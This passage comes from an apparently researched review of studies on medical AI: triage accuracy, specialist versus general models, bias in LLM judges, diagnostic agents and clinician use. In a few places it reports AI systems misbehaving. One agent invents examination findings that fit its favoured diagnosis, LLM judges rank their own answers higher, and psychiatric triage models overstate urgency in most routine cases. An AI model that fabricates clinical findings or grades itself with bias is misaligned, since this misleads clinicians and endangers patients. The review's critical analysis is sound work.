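This time, combining a patient-style message with a free answer did worst. An earlier version of the paper had argued that natural interaction restores the models' performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say this does not hold in general. The second study provides better evidence because it used the original cases and changed one thing at a time. The first changed both the format and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message).

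The 50% figure also needs interpretation. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters on the triage scale, and every answer they counted as under-triage was in the 24–48 hour category. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges often assigned the level below "now". Doctors can disagree about whether such advice is a dangerous error. The doctor who reviewed a small sample of answers considered 20 of 23 safe and disagreed with the original study's classification of the asthma case as an emergency.

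With the original prompts, the six models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. This doesn't rule out a weakness in ChatGPT Health, because the six were different models and the 17% covers only one of the 16 test conditions. In the first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models the symptoms-only emergencies under all 16 test conditions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 answers for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, so at least one other leading model had a similar weakness.

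No version of the test let the model ask a question and receive an answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment in this field is a test with scripted patient replies.

### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger test of psychiatric triage had more reassuring results for emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 112 vignettes to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in March 2026. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%).

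The models achieved this partly by recommending urgent care too often. They overstated the urgency of 54% of the routine cases, and 763 of their 786 errors (97%) were overestimates of urgency. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms, much as a clinical prediction model does when a hospital lowers its decision threshold. The 5.5% is hard to interpret without the 54%, because a tool that sent everybody to the emergency department would miss no emergencies.

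The answer format mattered much less here. The models recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they had to choose a level and 96.2% when they wrote a one-sentence recommendation. Their stated confidence gave no warning of missed emergencies, because it was high in about 96% of answers, including all 23 that missed an emergency.

The test conditions were fairly easy, because language models wrote the vignettes and the patients' messages, and each message contained every relevant fact. Two of the researchers are Microsoft employees, and the first author is a contractor there. Microsoft develops its own health assistant, which was not in the test.

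Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of its errors were in the versions of the vignettes without measurements.

### OpenEvidence's perfect score

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. In summer 2025, the company announced that its AI had scored 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, agrees in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* that an exam score is not the best way to evaluate the product in a clinical context.

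*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence and another specialist tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In this independent test, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on MedQA, which is based on the same licensing exam, about ten points below its perfect score. The difference is not a precise measure of the validation gap, because the questions may have differed and the perfect score came from a new reasoning model, which may not be the one the researchers tested.

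The general models also did better on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Graders check the model's next reply in each conversation against a list of criteria for that conversation. In the first version of the study, GPT-4.1 was the only grader. A peer reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the top performers, GPT-5. The researchers then replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three LLM judges, but these were the same three general models they were testing.

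They also tested the tools on 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's own GPT service. Twelve physicians, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which tool had produced them.

| Tool | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
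| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the specialist tools, but the differences were modest. No tool produced significantly more harmful content or invented facts than the others. OpenEvidence scored 2.84 for clarity and, if the four rated qualities counted equally, averaged about 3.4 for correctness, completeness and safety. Its low clarity score therefore accounts for part of its low overall rating.

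### The company's objections

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. One of its objections was that contamination had inflated the general models' scores on MedQA and HealthBench. That is a reasonable criticism of those two scores, but it applies equally to the company's own exam result if the exam questions were public. Contamination can't explain the physicians' ratings, because the hospital's questions had never been published.

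Another objection was that HealthBench rewards style. According to Kucharski, the company gave an example in which OpenEvidence scored 20% worse for not using a particular email header. A doctor looking up a drug interaction would not care about the header, so the objection is fair if such criteria are common, but one example doesn't show that they are.

The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. Published accounts don't show who is right.

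UpToDate complained about reproducibility. The researchers published sample questions and their grading scheme, but not the full set of 100. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, nevertheless found this part of the study the most convincing. Ghassemi also thought an overall rating would favour general models because they are more fluent.

### Physicians who preferred OpenEvidence

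A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), came to the opposite conclusion. It used questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026, which a language model reworded slightly to protect privacy. Its survey of physicians began four days after the first study appeared in June 2026. The 620 questions that received at least one rating form a public benchmark, Real-POCQi.

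In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and did not know which tools had written the answers. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a tool won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15% and tied in the rest, so OpenEvidence's win difference was 30 percentage points.

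OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy against the three general models combined was 24.7 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8) among physicians who saw only the text of the answers. It also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Many of the preferences were slight, and the lead in accuracy fell to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better" as wins.

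OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors are affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which tool was which. These precautions protect against a biased analysis, but the company still supplied the questions and recruited the graders.

The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. These respondents may have different preferences from other doctors. About half had OpenEvidence accounts and may have preferred a familiar style even with the tools' names hidden. The win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity can explain only part of the lead.

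Answer length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead either. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which probably hurt GPT-5.5, whose answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter. A greater concern is how carefully physicians could check the answers, since they took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five qualities.

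### Why did the results reverse?

The two studies differed in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Rating method | Each answer separately | Two answers side by side |
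| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | Programming interface |
| HealthBench graders | Three LLM judges | Physicians |
| Higher-rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

The studies differ most clearly in the source of their questions, which works like case mix. Each study drew its real questions from a service that one side runs or that resembles one side's product, and doctors probably ask the two services different kinds of questions. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, each study's findings could be correct for its own questions. Real-POCQi also leaves out follow-up questions and tasks such as summarising, where a general model might have an advantage.

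Both studies used questions from HealthBench, which allows a partial check. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was smaller on these questions (14.1 points on 187 questions), as one would expect if its own users' questions suited it. The 10.6-point difference between the two leads could be due to chance, since its rough confidence interval runs from −2 to 23. But OpenEvidence still led on HealthBench, whereas it trailed the general models there in Vishwanath and colleagues' study, so the source of the questions can't explain the whole reversal.

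Newer versions of the general models can't explain the conflicting results either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies and beat OpenEvidence in one but lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence may have changed between the two tests, but it has no public version number, so outsiders can't easily check. A peer reviewer of the first study also warned that OpenEvidence's website may give different answers from its programming interface.

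Grading is the remaining possible explanation. The LLM judges are probably not the cause, because Feng and colleagues asked three general models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, and the models generally put OpenEvidence first too. HealthBench's fixed criteria may matter more than who applies them, because an answer can lose points for omitting something that a doctor comparing two answers would not notice was missing. This is a guess, since neither study graded the same answers by both methods. On real questions, physicians did the grading in both studies and still disagreed.

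Another benchmark suggests that the true difference between specialist and general models may be small. On NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark of clinical safety by Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, a specialist model came first, but only by a very narrow margin over the best general model. A peer reviewer of Vishwanath and colleagues' paper pointed to this benchmark.

### Do LLM judges favour their own answers?

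Many benchmarks use LLM judges because they can grade thousands of answers cheaply. In Feng and colleagues' study, the judges agreed with physicians about the best tool but not about the rest of the ranking. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Agreement with the physicians' ranking averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges did not solve the problem, giving a tau of −0.07.

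A language model judging answers may rank its own first because it is biased or because they are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two explanations by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered all 620 Real-POCQi questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

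Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other judges ranked an answer by GPT-5.6 Sol fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol would typically rank it second.

The bias appeared even though the models' names were hidden, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. It was about the same when judges ranked the answers without a list of criteria. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. An answer twice as long also ranked 1.31 places higher on average.

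In the HealthBench result that OpenEvidence disputed, each of the three general models had a vote on the judging panel, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate had none. A majority vote limits the effect of one biased judge, so self-preference is unlikely to account for a large difference by itself. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so their study measures disagreement among judges but can't yet show which judge is closest to expert opinion.

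### What does independence add?

Independent testers have less reason to flatter a product, and they can look for failures that a benchmark score would not show. For example, the Mount Sinai team found that a remark playing down the symptoms could change ChatGPT Health's advice, and that its crisis messages were unreliable.

An independent test can still be poorly designed. The 52% figure comes from two scenarios, and it stayed in the paper's abstract after reviewers pointed this out. Independent testers can also have their own interests, since some work for a competitor or for a hospital building its own tool.

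Independence is also a matter of degree. Feng and colleagues' analysis was independent, but their questions and graders came through OpenEvidence, so their study is only partly an independent validation. A hospital should give it more weight than the company's exam score and less than a similar survey run by someone other than the company.

Published data did more than public argument to resolve these disputes. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their vignettes and answers, so others were able to trace the 52% to two scenarios and rerun the test in new formats. Feng and colleagues released their questions and ratings, and Ansari and colleagues used the questions to measure the bias of LLM judges. The most direct way to explain the OpenEvidence reversal would be to have one group of physicians grade answers to both sets of real questions in the same way. Feng and colleagues could not attempt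 this because the NYU Langone questions were not public.

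## How well are the results of diagnostic agents supported?

Diagnostic agents have outperformed physicians in several simulations run by the agents' developers, but there is no known independent test of the two most prominent, Microsoft's MAI-DxO and Google's AMIE. The simulations are good evidence that an agent can gather the facts of a case on its own, which exam questions don't test, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform with ordinary patients in a clinic.

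### How a simulated diagnosis works

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, introduced MAI-DxO and tested it with this procedure:

1. The researchers take a case with a known diagnosis and hide everything except two or three sentences about the patient.
2. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the whole file. It reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it specifically, and it refuses to give hints.
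3. At each turn, the agent asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It can commit only once.
4. An LLM judge compares that diagnosis with the true one on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.
5. Another program adds up the price of the tests and charges $300 for each visit.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795.

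The simulator also needs a reply when the agent orders a test that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper answered "not available", but this hinted that the agent was on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues let it invent plausible results. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Invented results are probably still tidier than real ones, since the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), a benchmark built from the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal conditions, returns "no recorded result" instead. This avoids invention, but the benchmark can't show what other tests would have revealed.

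### MAI-DxO on published puzzle cases

MAI-DxO is a layer of software around an existing language model. It makes the model play five doctors, who rank the possible diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to unnecessary spending and check the work. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The developers did not see the 56 most recent cases until they had settled the method. Twenty-one American and British physicians attempted those 56 cases through the same text interface.

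| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 82% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The figures for the AI systems cover all 304 cases, but the systems tended to do better on the 56 that the physicians saw. Most of those 56 appeared after the models' training ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. o3 also served as the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers. But when physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on only five, and on four of those they thought it was too strict.

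Nearly all the lead over physicians comes from o3 itself. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy by about 3 points, which could be due to chance, but cut the cost by 40%. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

The physicians were a weak comparator. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care, where they would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Microsoft also barred all of them from using search engines or other online sources, which was reasonable because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. The physicians' 20% score therefore measures what generalists can do from memory.

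An earlier Google study used 302 cases from the same series, gave physicians the whole case and allowed them up to ten guesses. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, reports that the correct diagnosis appeared in 44% of the physicians' lists and 59% of the lists from Google's model. The tasks in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that fairer conditions would considerably narrow the lead of AI systems without removing it.

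### What if most patients are healthy?

All 304 patients were ill, usually with something hard to diagnose, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, as they acknowledge. An agent that suspected serious disease in every patient would be penalized only for the cost of its tests.

Suppose an agent flags 90% of patients who have a serious disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, depends heavily on how common the disease is.

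| Among 1,000 patients | 50% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 450 of 500 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 50 of 500 | 98 of 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 450/500 = 90% | 18/116 = 16% |

The agent is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, five out of six alarms are false, and each false alarm could lead to a scan or a biopsy. The 90% figures are invented, because nobody has published a specificity for MAI-DxO. To measure it, researchers would have to include patients with minor complaints or nothing wrong.

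### AMIE with patient actors

Google tests AMIE, its conversational agent, mainly with actors who play patients from a script. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026), each actor consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 105 scenarios included some normal cases, and the actors could send skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. AMIE's first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 80% of scenarios, compared with 68% for the 19 physicians, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

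Liévin and colleagues (*Nature*, June 2026) tested a version of AMIE based on Gemini 1.5 Flash in 100 multi-visit scenarios. For the first visit, 95% of AMIE's management plans were appropriate, compared with 72% of those from 21 physicians. Julie Jacko, a health informatics researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, called the comparison somewhat asymmetric. The scoring was closely tied to clinical guidelines, which AMIE was designed to retrieve and physicians don't have to follow so strictly.

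Text chat may also have held the physicians back, since they seldom see patients that way. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested another Google agent, AI co-clinician, over live video between October 2025 and February 2026. This time the physicians outscored the agent on the quality of their list of possible diagnoses (84% to 73%) and on spotting warning signs (87% to 67%). The two were level on triage.

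The reversal may have causes other than the change of medium. The agent and the 20 scenarios were different, only three physicians took part, and the patients were played by junior doctors who graded each consultation and knew when they were talking to a human. But the result fits the suspicion that text chat makes an agent look better against physicians than it should, and it also shows that Google publishes results in which its agent does worse than physicians.

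### AMIE with real patients

The most informative test of AMIE took place at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for about the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had attended. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%.

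The 75% with real patients is close to the 80% with actors, but this small gap may understate how much performance AMIE lost, because the cases differed. For the study with actors, Saab and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous skin photographs and heart tracings. The clinic's patients each had a single complaint, and staff had already ruled out emergencies.

The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Treating clinicians received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, and these may have influenced some of them. Such influence can't explain the whole result, because accuracy was also high in the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

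Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as the clinicians' own, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The similar overall ratings are a good result for AMIE, since the clinicians had the large advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's chat.

A supervising physician watched all 100 chats and never had to stop one, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and Google's parent company funded it.

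### When the scoring favours the agent

MIRA, an agent from an academic group, works inside a simulated electronic health record. In *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Kather and colleagues, 2026), its developers tested it on 574 emergency cases from the MIMIC database, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview as the underlying models. Of 311 cases that ten physicians also attempted, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the physicians 78.1%.

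Real records are closer to practice than puzzle cases, but this set was enriched too. Peer reviewers of the first draft pointed out that every patient had been ill enough to be admitted and that the researchers had left out ambiguous diagnoses. The reviewers also found an example of unfair scoring. In that draft, MIRA matched 94.6% of patients' existing medications and the physicians only 5.1%, but MIRA had been instructed to list every drug, while physicians got no credit for writing "continue home meds", a normal hospital instruction.

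MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the extra information could itself explain the higher accuracy. Unlike Microsoft's study, this one did not count the cost of tests, so there was little penalty for ordering more of them.

### Do errors multiply?

An agent has to get many steps right, so small error rates can compound. If each of ten steps is correct 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, all ten will be correct 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). At 95% per step, the figure is 60%. High accuracy on single exam questions therefore doesn't guarantee a good consultation.

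The calculation underestimates an agent's success if the agent notices its mistakes. If it caught half of them in time, the success rate per step would in effect rise from 98% to 99%, and ten steps would succeed about 90% of the time. The calculation also doesn't apply to a result such as MAI-DxO's 80%, which comes from complete simulated consultations and so already includes the errors made along the way.

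There is some evidence that agents correct themselves. Nori and colleagues read cases in which MAI-DxO and o3 on its own disagreed. They found that MAI-DxO had often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 kept its initial diagnosis. Shah and colleagues ran a more controlled test. Their agent has one part that talks to the patient and another, the planner, that monitors and corrects the conversation. Without the planner, the agent did worse in every area they scored. But the planner also decides what to ask next, so not all of the benefit comes from catching errors.

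The Boston study is less encouraging. AMIE's confidence rose as patients answered more questions, but its list of possible diagnoses improved only in conversations that ended with the right diagnosis. AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the expected course of the case. This kind of error is hard for an agent to catch because the false finding supports the diagnosis it already favours. None of these studies measured what share of errors the agents corrected.

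### Has anyone else repeated these tests?

No independent replication of Microsoft's figures is known. *GraphDx* (2026) came closest, running the MAI-DxO design on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3 as a baseline for its own agent. It used different models and a different simulator, so its results can't confirm or refute the 80% figure.

AMIE has no known independent test either. The hospital in Boston worked with Google on the real-patient study, so that study wasn't independent. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that independent evaluation is impossible because AMIE isn't open source. MIRA is open source, so other researchers can test it.

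Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions in Utah under staged oversight, has also published its own comparison of the system with clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent care visits by telehealth. These were ordinary patients, which is an advantage over puzzle cases. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. However, the system and the clinician can agree and both be wrong, and a language model did part of the grading. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether to renew a prescription.

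Outsiders rarely test clinical prediction models, especially those that others can't easily use, so the similar lack of independent tests of these agents is not a sign that they fail. Dominic Oliver, an Oxford researcher who has consulted for Google DeepMind, noted in June 2026 that the work on AMIE and MIRA was roughly two years old and that versions with newer models may be more capable. Tests of general-purpose models in simulated consultations can't replace independent tests of the agents, because results differ so much from one model to the next.

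## What changes when doctors and patients use the tool?

An accurate tool improves care only if somebody acts on its advice and would have made a worse decision without it. In one large experiment, members of the public did no better with a chatbot than with a search engine. Clinicians in Kenya wrote better notes with a language-model tool, but their patients did not clearly recover more often. AI-supported mammography had a much better result in a randomised trial, so not all medical AI has this problem.

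### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients. In 20 cases the tool is right and the doctor alone would be wrong, and in 8 cases the reverse is true. In the rest, the tool's advice makes no difference. The tool alone is therefore 12 percentage points more accurate than the doctor. If the doctor follows half of its advice in both groups, 10 decisions improve and 4 get worse, a net gain of 6, or half the tool's advantage. If the doctor follows 30% of the correct advice and 75% of the wrong advice, 6 decisions improve and 6 get worse, so the tool doesn't improve overall accuracy.

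In an early trial of GPT-4, most of the model's advantage over physicians disappeared when physicians used it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a median score of 76% on written cases for physicians who could use the model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Doctors have been more accurate with a model's help, but they have also accepted some of its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw a model's answer. They adopted 77% of correct recommendations when the answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, compared with 34% when it didn't. But they resisted only 35% of incorrect recommendations that came with such a citation, compared with 92% of those that didn't.

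At these rates, the doctor in the example would gain about 6 correct decisions per 100 patients from answers without a supporting citation and 10 from answers with one. Citations would still help overall, but with them the doctor would abandon five correct decisions, compared with fewer than one without them. The true effect of a citation may be smaller, because the physicians judged whether it supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer may have been more likely to say it did.

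### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 British adults, run between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, then named the conditions that might explain them and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

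Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

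The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

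Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The haemorrhage case supports that, but the experiment did not find that people using chatbots chose worse care than people using a web search. The participants also weren't ill, so if the model asked about a symptom the scenario didn't mention, they couldn't check for it as a real patient could.

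All three models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study of 13,917 people in which agents that began with a structured symptom interview diagnosed more accurately than chatbots that let the user direct the conversation. This suggests that some of the lost information can be recovered, but users with a better list of diagnoses must still decide what to do.

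### Where did the 61 points go?

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Bean and colleagues' data, changing one condition at a time to find where the fall from 95% to 34% occurred.

| What the researchers scored | Relevant condition named | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the complete case, written by doctors | 95% | – |
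| Model's answer to one message in the user's own words | 83% | 12 |
| Model's answers over a conversation of several turns | 64% | 19 |
| User's final answer | 34% | 30 |

Part of the last loss comes from how the study counts success. Bean and colleagues found that the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed only 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. If a model suggests one right and one wrong condition, the conversation counts as a success, but a user who picks one of the two at random will be right only half the time.

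Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each loss depends on the order of the steps. Suppose they had introduced the conversation first, with all the doctors' information still in the opening message. The model would have had little left to ask, and accuracy might have fallen only to 90%. Switching to users' own wording would then have lowered it to 64%. The two steps together would still lower accuracy by 31 points, but most of the loss would seem to come from the wording.

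The nearly even split between the conversation and the decision also depends on the order in which the losses are calculated. In the last step, the users' success rate was 53% of the model's (34/64). If the same ratio applied when the model had the complete case, the decision would reduce accuracy from 95% to about 50%, a loss of 45 points, leaving 16 points for the wording and the conversation. The decomposition is therefore a rough guide to which problems are large, and it comes from a single experiment.

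A benchmark built from users' own messages and whole conversations could have revealed the first 31 points of the fall, from 95% to about 64%. Its developers could also have used the failed conversations to improve the model's questions. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the answers, which researchers can measure only by observing people's decisions.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far above the real users' rate, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Developers have tested diagnostic agents mostly on simulated patients and actors, so those results may also be a poor guide to how the agents perform with real patients.

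### AI Consult in Kenya

Clinicians should be better than the public at judging a model's advice. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. Version 2 shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

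*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by Penda and OpenAI. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

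This result also depended on how Penda got clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached clinicians and showed them how their responses to alerts compared with their peers'. The effect grew after that, so a hospital that only installs the software should expect a smaller one.

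OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewing physicians. Blinding limits the bias this could cause, but the reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Fuller notes can make the same care look better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

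### What do the Kenyan percentages count?

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They judged the advice consistent with local guidelines in 99% of encounters and potentially harmful in 7.8%, or 115. Only 14 responses were inconsistent with the guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful responses were consistent with them. Advice can follow the guideline for one disease and still omit a more dangerous diagnosis, and such omissions were among the most common problems.

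Harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of the 115 encounters (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. Sivanathan and colleagues give 59%, probably because they added two rounded percentages. Agweyu and colleagues contrast the 58% with 22% for beneficial advice, and Kucharski repeats the conclusion that clinicians were more likely to adopt harmful than beneficial advice.

These two percentages measure different things. The 22% seems to be the 118 records in which the tool reduced a risk, divided by the 547 in which the clinician's first notes contained one, so it is not the share of all good advice that clinicians accepted. The paper's abstract also describes the risk as fully mitigated in all 118 records, but according to the results section, the tool removed the risk in 67 and only reduced it in 51.

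Inertia could explain part of the contrast. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. Clinicians could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, but they had to change something to benefit from good advice. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters.

Clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful advice in 362 encounters, more than five times the number in which they adopted harmful advice. One reason may be that the tool sometimes suggested tests or drugs that the clinics didn't have, which made clinicians trust it less. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the tool's advice.

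### Did the patients do better?

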